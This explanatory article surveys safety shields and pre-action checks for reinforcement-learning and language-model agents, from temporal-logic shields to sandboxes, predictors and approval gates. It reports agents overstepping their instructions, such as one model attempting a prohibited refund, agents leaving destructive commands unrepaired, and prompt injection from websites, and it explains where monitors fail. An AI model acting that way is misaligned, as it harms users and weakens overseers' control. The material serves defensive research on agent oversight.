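The safety requirement is that something bad must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for terms such as "always" and "at the next step". For a water tank, G(level > 0) means that the level is always above zero. Software translates the requirement into a safety automaton, a small state machine that reads each event and stores as much of the past as is needed to check the requirement. For example, if a valve has to stay open for three seconds, the automaton counts the seconds. A sequence of events meets the requirement if it never takes the automaton into an unsafe state.

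The model of the environment is an abstraction, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect the requirement, such as the water's temperature. It has to be conservative, meaning it allows for everything the real environment can do, but it may also allow for things that never happen.

The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a safety game between the agent and the environment:

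1. It pairs every state of the automaton with every state of the abstraction.
2. It removes the pairs in which the agent has already broken the requirement.
3. It removes any pair from which the environment can force the game into a removed pair, whatever the agent does.
4. It repeats the third step until there is nothing left to remove.

The remaining pairs form the winning region, W, from which the agent can always stay safe. If the game is in state g and the latest observation is l, the shield allows the actions

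{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W },

where δ gives the next state of the game.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a water tank holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. An open valve lets in one or two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. After each change, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. The game for this tank has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. This limit follows from the requirement and the flow rates, so nobody had to write it into a rule.

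### A car approaching a cliff

Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car is d cells from the cliff and has speed v. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or leave it unchanged, and it then moves that many cells. If it brakes at every step, the distance it travels before stopping is

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2.

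The car can stop in time exactly when v(v − 1)/2 is less than d, so the winning region contains the states that meet this condition. The table shows its options when d = 7 and v = 4.

| Action | New speed | Cells left | Cells needed to stop | Can it still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 5 | 2 | 10 | No |
| Keep the same speed | 4 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Brake | 3 | 4 | 3 | Yes |

The shield therefore allows only braking. If the car were one cell closer, it would go over the cliff on the third step even if it braked every time. The program computes this by working backwards, first removing the state with one cell left at speed 2, then three cells left at speed 3, then six cells left at speed 4.

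An agent that keeps its speed at d = 7 is acting as if it could still stop later. The shield catches this wrong forecast even if the agent never states it, because the shield uses its own prediction of where each action can lead. But it only catches an agent's errors if they could lead it to violate the requirement, so it does nothing if the agent is wrong about how much fuel the car will use.

### Listing safe actions and correcting unsafe ones

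A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, which for the car at d = 7 and v = 4 contains only "brake". A post-posed shield passes on the agent's choice if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe action.

A shield that gives the agent a list of safe actions needs an agent that can limit itself to that list. A shield that replaces unsafe actions works with an already trained agent that doesn't know about the shield, but the replacement may not suit what the agent was trying to do. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. In one of their tests, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding another moving robot, and only a shielded agent that ranked three actions found the best route.

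When the shield rejects an action during training, the agent can receive either a penalty or the reward for the replacement action. Either way, it may still choose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay in place.

### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields are correct, in the following sense:

if the abstraction allows for everything the environment does, every shielded run meets the requirement.

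This holds no matter how badly the agent has learned. They also proved that the shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

The shields were tested in simulation on grid worlds, a car driving around a block, a submarine game and a water tank. Each shield with a reported computation time took at most two seconds to compute. The shielded car never hit a wall and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. These tests show that shields can work without slowing learning, but the abstractions matched the simulated environments.

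In the cliff example, the abstraction assumes that braking always works. Suppose the road is wet and the first braking step fails. The car stays at speed 4 and moves four cells, which leaves it three cells from the cliff. Even if the brakes work at the next step, it moves three more cells and goes over. The shield approved the first action because braking was safe according to the abstraction. It approved the second because, in Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any event that the abstraction rules out counts as a win for the agent, and the shield allows everything from then on.

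A more cautious abstraction could let braking fail once. The worst time for this is the first step, when it adds v cells to the stopping distance, so the condition becomes v(v + 1)/2 < d. A car at speed 4 would then need at least 11 cells. This shield would have forced the car to slow down earlier, but it would also do so on dry roads, where many of its interventions would be unnecessary.

If braking can fail at any step, the environment in the game can make it fail every time. The winning region then contains only states in which the car is stationary, so the shield never lets the car set off.

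### Allowing a small risk

One solution is to permit actions with a small enough probability of causing a violation. This requires a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a tool that computes this kind of shield. It defines the risk of action a in state s as

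risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′),

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent could achieve from there. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen limit.

Suppose each attempt to brake on the wet road has a 5 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. For a car seven cells from the cliff at speed 3, the risk is about 1 per cent if it brakes, 14 per cent if it keeps its speed and 100 per cent if it accelerates. A 5 per cent risk limit allows only braking, while a 20 per cent limit also allows the car to keep its speed.

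At speed 4, the car survives only if braking works four times in a row, so even braking has a risk of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. No action meets the 5 per cent limit. In such cases, TempestPy's preemptive shield lists the least risky action, so a listed action may still exceed the limit.

TempestPy can also replace probabilities with an opponent's choices, which gives a worst-case guarantee like that of the original shields. Users have to supply the model in a specialised language called PRISM, and a function that maps each observation to one of the model's states. The tool generates models automatically for a family of small grid worlds, but Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that building one for another environment can take considerable effort.

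### Small risks that add up

A limit on each action's risk doesn't cap the risk of a whole run. The risk formula assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, but the agent may take another permitted risk at the next step. If a shortcut has a 4 per cent chance of causing a crash, a shield with a 5 per cent limit will allow it every time. An agent that takes 20 such shortcuts has a 56 per cent chance of crashing.

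*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar type, δ-shields, which block an action if it raises the risk too far above the lowest achievable level. In the paper's tests, one version let the overall chance of failure exceed the limit in 12 of 36 combinations of environment, agent and limit. The table shows two of the combinations, both with an agent that had learned to pursue reward without regard to safety.

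| Shield | Battery management, limit 5%: chance of failure | Choices allowed | Slippery corridor, limit 10%: chance of failure | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, no avoidable risk | 0% | 77% | 0% | 2% |
| δ-shield | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Heck and colleagues' shield, built from logs | 5.0% | 85% | 10.0% | 20% |

In the first environment, the δ-shield never intervened, although the chance of failure was nearly ten times the limit. In the second, it was as strict as the classical shield and blocked almost everything. The shield built from logs stayed within both limits and allowed more choices than the classical shield.

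Heck and colleagues also proved that no shield of this kind can have every desirable property. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and an action that is certain to cause an accident, and the overall chance of an accident must not exceed 50 per cent. The agent may plan to take the dangerous action in either room, but not in both.

The shield's only input is the room the agent has entered. If it allows the dangerous action in both rooms, an agent that always takes it will always have an accident. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent whose overall plan is acceptable. So the shield must either permit some unsafe plans or block some safe ones. Heck and colleagues proved that this problem exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent.

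Shields built from the agent's logs always keep to the limit, so they have to block some acceptable plans. A program goes through the choices in the logs and adds each one to the permitted set only if the worst agent the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In the coin-toss example, once the program has added one dangerous action, it cannot add the other.

The program can also learn while the agent works, but it has to wait until the end of a run before it permits new actions, because updating the shield during a run could make an accident certain. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a dangerous action, and the program updated the shield as soon as the agent entered one. Permitting that room's dangerous action would seem acceptable because the shield would still block the one in the other room, but this would be true whichever room the agent entered.

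### A budget for risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the coin-toss problem by asking the agent for more information. The agent starts with a violation budget, the highest probability of breaking the requirement that the designers will allow. Before each step, it chooses an action and assigns a budget to each possible next state. With a budget of 50 per cent, it could assign 100 per cent to the first room and 0 per cent to the second, since these average 50 per cent. After the toss, the shield has the agent's planned budgets for both rooms.

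Their shield also deals with uncertain probabilities. For each state s and action a, a program uses samples to work out a set 𝒫(s, a) of transition probabilities that fit the data. It then computes β(s), an upper bound on the chance of a violation if the agent is as careful as possible and the true probabilities are the worst in the set. The bound is 1 in states where the agent has already broken the requirement. In all other states, it satisfies

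β(s) ≥ min over a of max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[β(s′)],

where E_P is the average over next states s′ under the probabilities P. If the agent has budget y and asks for budget v(s′) in each next state, the shield allows action a only if

max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[v(s′)] ≤ y, with v(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′.

The first condition stops the agent from exceeding its budget, even in the worst case. The second leaves it enough budget to continue from any state it reaches. If the agent picks its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over its possible actions.

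The size of the sets depends on how much data there is. Suppose engineers test the car's brakes 100 times on a wet road and see two failures. The estimated failure rate is 2 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 7 per cent. For the car at d = 7 and v = 4, the estimate gives a risk of about 8 per cent, while the top of the interval gives about 25 per cent. If the budget is 10 per cent, a shield that uses the estimate will let the car get into this position, but a robust shield won't. With 200 failures in 10,000 tests, the top of the interval drops to about 2.3 per cent, which gives a risk of about 9 per cent, so both shields would allow the position.

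Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved two main results about their shield. The first is soundness. If p is the initial budget and the true probabilities lie within the learned sets, then

P(violation) ≤ p for every agent that obeys the shield.

The sets are themselves estimates, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, which was 95 per cent in the experiments. The second result is optimality. Let J be the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Under some technical conditions,

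J(best behaviour the shield allows) ≥ J(best safe behaviour) − ε.

The loss ε is zero if "safe" means safe for every probability in the sets and β is as low as possible. Sets that are wider than necessary cause an additional loss compared with the best safe behaviour in the real environment, but this loss shrinks as data accumulates.

### Shields built from estimated probabilities

The researchers compared their robust shields with shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. They used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, and took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With small and moderate samples, the other shields often failed to meet the safety requirement, though their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement in every case where the program could build one.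 Their agents earned less at first, but as the samples grew, their rewards came close to those of agents with a perfectly known model.

The safety figures are approximate, because each evaluation covered only 15 episodes and the researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The robust method also needs a lot of data. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement. The researchers sampled every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, in a simulator.

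Even a large sample can't prove that an event is impossible. Brakes that never locked in 10,000 tests might still lock in the next 10,000. The researchers therefore either told the program which transitions were possible or assumed that every possible transition had at least a certain probability. Under that assumption, enough samples make it very unlikely that the program has missed a transition.

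A shield can also learn from the agent's experience, but it then gives weaker protection. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, built an automaton from the record of an agent's training and updated it as training went on. The shield blocks an action if it has led to trouble before in the same situation or in one that the automaton treats as similar. It allows actions that the agent hasn't tried, because otherwise the agent couldn't explore. The shield significantly reduced undesired events in training, but the agent could still make a new kind of mistake once.

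### Rules about the order of tool calls

An agent that books flights or handles refunds works with databases and outside services that are too large to model state by state. Developers can still apply part of the method by writing temporal rules about the agent's tool calls. These rules usually set which calls must come before others and include little or no prediction of what a call will do.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, Agent-C. Under one of its rules, an agent must identify a customer by email before opening an order, and the order must belong to that customer. When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C reads any facts it needs from the database without changing them. A solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can be true, then checks whether the call would break a rule. If it would,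 Agent-C has the model generate another call.

In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, even though its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

On simulated retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the rate of compliance with the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Agent-C checks every call against the rules, so one would expect perfect compliance, and the share of tasks completed while obeying the rules is more informative. That share rose only from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Sonnet and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. The agents failed the remaining tasks without breaking any rules.

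Agent-C constrains the order of calls and checks their preconditions, but it doesn't model their effects. For example, it can confirm that a refund goes to the right card, but it can't predict that the refund will also cancel a discount on the customer's other purchases. A developer could write a rule against refunds in that situation, but would first have to know about the effect.

Blocking an agent's calls also can't ensure that it does something it is supposed to do. Agent-C's rules can require that one call follow another, such as closing a file after opening it. If the agent tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C can end the session with an error, but the file stays open.

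### A game between the agent and its tools

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks ahead and keeps track of unfinished duties. It starts from a written manual, such as a company's rules for business travel. One language model translates the manual into formal rules, a second writes test cases, and a third settles disagreements between them. A program then turns the temporal rules into a game in which the agent's moves are tool calls and the environment's moves are the results.

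In the MENTOR example, the agent must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 kilometres, and must complete a booking before it finishes. The distance check can return a short or long distance, and a booking can succeed or fail. MENTOR marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. It also marks calls that help the agent complete its duties, and it normally prevents the agent from finishing while a duty remains.

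A separate solver checks the details of each call. The company allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is available. If the agent tries to book business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests an economy booking.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and measured how often an agent succeeded in all five runs.

| Set of tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
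|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Most of the improvements were substantial, but the shielded agents were still far from reliable. This may be partly because language models supply both the rules and some of the facts. The first model's rules can agree with the second model's test cases without matching the manual. While the agent works, another language model translates the user's request and any tool results from ordinary language into the terms that the rules use. If this model misreads 400 kilometres as a long distance, MENTOR will allow the flight.

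MENTOR models only some of an action's effects. The game includes the results relevant to the manual, such as whether a booking succeeded, and the shield accounts for each of them. The game leaves out anything else a booking changes, such as the balance on the company's card.

### Robot commands with hidden steps

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on effects that a robot's command doesn't mention. For example, a plan may contain only the command "go to the laboratory", even though the shortest route passes through a construction area that the robot must avoid. Checking the command alone will not reveal this problem.

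GARV stores the building as a graph of connected places. For each command, a contract lists every route that the robot's navigation software might take, along with any other documented effects. For example, the command to inspect an object may also make the robot travel to it. GARV follows each route through the graph and updates an automaton for the safety rule at every place along the way. It certifies a plan only if

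every sequence of events that the contract allows meets the safety rule.

Otherwise, it returns a route that breaks the rule. If the navigation software can follow a prescribed route, GARV also looks for the shortest safe one.

A check has to cover every route the robot is allowed to take, not just the one the software is expected to choose. In one test, two routes were equally short, but only one was safe. GARV did not certify the plan because the contract allowed the robot to take either route.

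The researchers first tested 28 hand-made cases. GARV exposed the hazard in all 12 cases where the command concealed it, accepted all 14 safe plans and rejected two openly unsafe ones. They then tested 14 cases with plans from SPINE, a language-model planner, and safety rules from RoboGuard. In two of these, RoboGuard had the correct rule against entering the construction area but approved a plan whose route went through it, because the plan left out the event that would have triggered the rule. In Taheri and colleagues' tests, by contrast, RoboGuard approved harmful plans because its rules were wrong. Another five cases produced no verdict because SPINE and RoboGuard wrote inspection commands in different formats.

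GARV predicts effects more directly than Agent-C or MENTOR because it computes where a command will take the robot. For a fixed forbidden area, though, a much simpler method gave the same results as GARV in 90 tests on artificial maps. That method deletes the forbidden place from the graph and searches for the shortest remaining path. GARV is more useful when the rule depends on what has already happened, such as when the robot may enter an area only after visiting a checkpoint.

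Das and colleagues proved that a certificate is correct if the contract includes everything the robot's software can do and the automaton recognises every violation. They tested their method only on fixed graphs, without a physical robot. A missing corridor, an outdated map or an undocumented effect could make the certificate wrong, as the wet road did for the car.

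## Trying the action first in a simulator or sandbox

Contracts and rules cover only the effects that someone wrote down. To find other effects, a check can run the action on a copy of the environment and examine the result. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a project. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". Nobody can tell from the command alone what it will delete, because a project file called the Makefile defines what "clean" does. In one project it deletes only the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's history.

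The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the current state of the environment.
2. Run the action on the copy.
3. Compare the result with the safety requirements, and with the agent's forecast if it has stated one.
4. If the result is acceptable, keep it or repeat the action in the real environment. Otherwise, discard the copy.

The copy can be anything from a list of facts to a duplicate of a working computer.

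### A kitchen described in symbols

SIMMER simulates a kitchen as a list of facts, which a program updates after each action. Lu and colleagues took its 77 actions and 262 objects from online recipes. GPT-5.4 drafted the definitions and people corrected them.

The program goes through the plan's actions in order, records any whose preconditions fail, and updates the state, including changes the plan doesn't mention, such as contamination spreading from raw meat to other food. At the end, it searches the final state for unresolved problems, such as a stove that is still on. It can't judge contamination until then, because contaminated food is a problem only if nobody cooks it before serving.

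Six language models each planned 100 cooking tasks. The best model produced 17 error-free plans, and the average was about seven. Depending on the model, 29 to 56 per cent of plans contained a latent failure, and 20 to 45 per cent contained a failure that no later action could undo.

Lu and colleagues then told the models to predict the state changes before each action, look for hazards and revise the action if necessary. Claude Opus 4.6's latent failures fell from 1.06 to 0.30 per plan, a reduction of 72 per cent and the largest in the test. The share of its plans with any latent failure fell much less, from 29 to 20 per cent. The models did the predicting themselves and the program only scored their plans, so these results aren't evidence for an external check.

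Two other methods let GPT-5.4 see the program's updated state after each step. Immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06 with one method and 0.28 with the other, but latent failures rose from 1.11 per plan to 1.98 and 1.91. The updates did not reveal these latent failures in advance, and replanning added actions that could cause more of them. To catch latent failures, a check would have to run the whole plan, including the final search, before the robot starts, which none of the methods in the comparison did.

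A simulator also needs a list of hazards to look for. GPT-5.4's latent failures stayed at about 1.1 per plan when it only tracked the state, but fell by half when it only looked for safety hazards.

### Simulators for laboratories, networks and aircraft

In an automated laboratory, a bad instruction can damage equipment or waste materials. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write instructions for laboratory robots and a physics simulator runs them first. The software that controls the real robots sends the same commands to the simulated ones. The simulator reports, in English, unintended collisions, missing plates and positions that a robot can't reach, and the language model revises the instructions until they run without errors. The researchers then used the system to have real robots carry out a standard DNA-copying procedure from start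 to finish without human help.

Passing the simulation shows only that the robots can physically carry out the instructions. The simulator doesn't model liquids, chemistry or biology, and an experiment that uses the wrong amounts can still pass, so a researcher also reviews the instructions.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system at Google that keeps a record of everything in a real laboratory, including the liquid in each container, though it only counts the liquid's volume. Before the robots carry out a set of commands, VERID runs the commands on a copy of this record. In one case, an agent issued a command to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. VERID rejected the command because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was only 71.2 millimetres long. The agent then used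 seven tips.

VERID missed errors that depended on how liquids move. In one experiment, each step should have halved the concentration of a dye. The agent placed the pipette tips at the bottom of each well, where dense dye had settled, so each step carried forward about 70 per cent of the dye instead of 50. In another experiment, dye stuck to the inside of seven tips and added about 41 per cent to the amount they delivered. The eighth tip, the only accurate one, appeared to be faulty. In both cases, only measurements after the real run revealed the problem. These were case studies with dyed water, so they don't show what share of errors VERID catches.

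Engineers already test changes to computer networks in a similar way. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a 2026 survey, describes tools such as Batfish, which works out how a proposed configuration would direct traffic. Engineers then introduce the change in phases, monitor the results and reverse it if necessary. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to copy a network, of which the more faithful can represent only smaller networks.

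| Copy of the network | Fidelity | Scale | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model, such as Batfish | Low to medium | High | Covers routes but not the volume of traffic |
| Simulation | Medium | Medium | Needs the network's layout from another tool |
| Emulation, which can run the routers' own software | High | Low | Needs a lot of computing power |
| Physical replica | Highest | Lowest | Can test only a limited part of the network |

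Aether uses language models to write tests for each network change and runs them on a copy of the network. It checks for unexpected differences between the network before and after the change, and a person makes the final decision. Auge and colleagues report that Aether detected all the errors in a set of artificial changes and past incidents at a large internet provider, in six to seven minutes. Engineers already knew about the past incidents, so this doesn't show how well Aether would detect a new kind of fault.

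An agent can also use a simulator to correct a side effect. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that works on a simulated power grid. In one example, it disconnects a line, recalculates the power flow, and finds that the voltage is too high at two points. It then lowers the generator settings and runs the calculation again. It keeps adjusting and recalculating until every voltage is within 5 per cent of its normal value and no line is overloaded, or it runs out of attempts.

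Fighter aircraft use a much faster check of this kind. The US Air Force began fitting its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16s in 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with ordinary low flying. Like a shield, the system makes its own prediction, so it could in principle also protect an aircraft flown by a neural network. But it can't avoid an obstacle that is missing from its map.

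### Running the real command on a copy of the computer

For software, the copy can run the same code as the real system. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Before each shell command, Caper saves the container's state. It then runs the command with the network switched off and records what happens.

The raw record for a typical command is about 60 kilobytes, most of it routine. A program reduces this to a report of about one kilobyte, listing changed files, attempted network connections, output, and any access to passwords or other protected data. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves the command, the container keeps the new state, so the command needn't run again. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

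Caper checks whether the effects are acceptable, not whether the agent predicted them. It can still catch a wrong forecast when the unexpected effect is harmful. In one test, a user asked the agent to update a database with the command "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the language model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update part of the command.

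To test whether observing the effects helps, the researchers created 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command but safe code inside the tool. The table shows how the approving model performed when given different information.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
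|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | – |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The same language model made the predictions by reading the command and the files it referred to. Using them prevented harm in about four more tasks than using the observed effects did. But the model was still uncertain about the predictions, so it blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins, compared with one when it had the observed effects.

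The approving model must also be able to recognise harm. Given the observed effects, a weaker model blocked only 4.9 per cent of harmless twins, compared with 53.9 per cent without them, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 per cent.

It also matters who judges the effects. An earlier system, YoloFS, shows the agent what changed after each command and relies on the agent to undo any damage. With YoloFS, 35.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. In 36 of the 102 runs, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those runs ended in harm.

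In a broader set of 682 programming tasks, 6.7 per cent ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8 per cent with the best of the six existing systems and 19.7 per cent without approval. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command, and a typical decision by the language model took about three seconds.

### Neural networks that predict consequences

If no simulator or sandbox is available, a neural network can predict an action's consequences. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this. The model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task and a set of safety rules taken from documents. It predicts the next screen and the action's longer-term effect on the task, then lists any rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its action and plan.

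In one of their examples, an agent changes a computer's main version of Python to make a project run. The project then works, but other programs that need the old version may stop working. The change would probably pass a check that covers only the immediate result.

The researchers tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules rose from 87.0 to 99.0 per cent. On WASP, which tests whether malicious instructions on websites can mislead an agent, that share rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent. The agent also completed more tasks on both benchmarks.

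Most of this improvement came from avoiding immediate risks. The published percentages imply that 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved delayed risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these tasks without SafePred and in all 44 with it. The paper gives SafePred's success rate on these tasks as 35 per cent, the same as for the whole benchmark, but its other results imply that the correct figure is 25 per cent, or 11 tasks. Without SafePred, the agent succeeded in 10.

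*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much faster predictor. A language model converts the agent's observations and actions into lists of numbers. A small neural network uses these to keep a summary of the run so far and predict how the proposed action would change it. From that prediction, the network calculates one score for how likely the action is to cause immediate harm and another for how strongly the run as a whole appears to be heading towards harm.

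The second score can be weak for many steps before anything bad happens, so DreamGuard also uses its averages over time. It combines the evidence with a formula called a noisy-or:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂m)(1 − w₃r).

Here h is the score for immediate harm, m is a long-running average of the second score, r is its recent average, and the w terms are weights. If all the weights are 1 and h, m and r are all 0.2, then S is about 0.49, so several weak signs can add up to a much stronger one. DreamGuard stops the agent if S or h exceeds a limit, which the researchers set using safe runs to control the number of false alarms.

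Lin and colleagues compared DreamGuard with SafePred on four sets of recorded runs.

| Test set | DreamGuard: unsafe runs flagged | DreamGuard: safe runs flagged | SafePred: unsafe runs flagged | SafePred: safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

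DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, but the researchers had trained it on other runs from the same collection. Judging by the percentages, this test seems to have had only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. DreamGuard took about 0.025 seconds per action, while SafePred averaged at least seven seconds in every test.

SafePred's results here look much worse than those in its own paper, but the two studies measured different things. SafePred's developers counted the tasks in which an agent followed the rules, including those in which it would have followed them without SafePred. Lin and colleagues counted how many unsafe runs SafePred flagged. They were also testing a competitor to their own system.

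Neither neural network counts as a store, because people can't inspect the knowledge behind its predictions. SafePred's safety rules are readable, but its predictions come from a language model that may make the same mistakes as the agent. DreamGuard predicts a list of numbers with no readable meaning.

### Effects that a copy can't show

A sandbox can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent email, so Caper switches off the network and reports any attempt to use it. This makes the test safer, but a command can't get a reply from an outside service. The sandbox could supply an artificial reply, but the rest of the test would then depend on whether that reply was realistic.

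Another approach is to delay outside effects until the end of the task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds messages and other outgoing requests in an outbox. The system then checks all of these together before releasing them. This can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and send the summary to colleagues. Each step seems reasonable, but the message could reveal information derived from the key.

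In a test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks before they caused a forbidden effect, while methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14. An outbox can show what a message contains and who will receive it, but not how people will react. For instance, if an agent plans to email customers about a price rise, a copy of the company's computers won't show how many will cancel.

A test may also end before an effect appears. A command might schedule a program to delete files at midnight, after the test has ended. Caper's approving model is instructed to look for actions that a command sets up for later, but it receives the results of only one run. The program could behave differently next time because of the date, a random number or a difference between the sandbox and the real computer. A simulator can skip ahead in time, as VERID does when an experiment has to wait, but it shows only the slow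 effects that its model includes. An agent trained in a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

### When the real system changes after the test

Even a perfect copy can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 types of database operation. In one, an agent is about to release a dataset that has passed validation when another program changes the database. The change may matter, for example if the data now fails validation, or it may be a harmless update to an audit record.

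When the researchers deliberately introduced changes between the check and the action, 45.5 per cent of actions were unsafe, the same share as with no check. Such changes would be less common in normal use, but the test shows that an earlier check does not protect against them.

The researchers then tested three checks that the database performed as part of the action. None allowed an unsafe action under the conditions they were designed to cover, but some blocked safe actions more often than others.

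| When the database blocks the action | Actions blocked after a harmless change | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| If anything has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| If the relevant record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| If the action no longer meets its safety conditions | 0% | 74.4% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of all the trials, including those in which the database should have blocked the action.

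The database detects a changed record by comparing the record's current version number with the number it had when the agent read it. The software should store that earlier number, because language models sometimes report it incorrectly. When the check relied on the number in the model's proposal, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe actions. Some models gave a number they hadn't seen, and it happened to match the record's new version.

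A sandbox can use a similar check before it keeps a result. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent's likely next actions in advance, then checks whether any file that an action read has since changed. If one has, the system runs that action again.

Checking the safety conditions at the last moment worked best in Zheng and colleagues' test, but it covers only the conditions that someone has listed. It missed all five unlisted hazards that the researchers tried.

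## What the agent does with a warning

A check that finds a problem is useful only if a better action follows. Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's names, and a check detects them. The check could warn the agent, which might publish the report anyway. It could block the action, or replace it with a safe one such as saving the report privately. It could send back an explanation and request a new plan, or refer the decision to a person. Blocking keeps the names private for now, but whether the user gets a usable report depends on what the agent does next.

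### Advisory and binding predictions

Zhao and colleagues compared advice with blocking while agents worked on simulated office and household tasks. In the advisory version, the agent received a prediction only if it asked for one. In the blocking version, a binding gate checked the agent's actions automatically. The predictor was the same language model as the agent.

The table shows the results for office tasks, on scales from 0 to 100. An agent loses safety points when it exceeds its limits on using tools, opening data or sharing information. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished work.

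| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Advisory | Binding | Completion: no prediction | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

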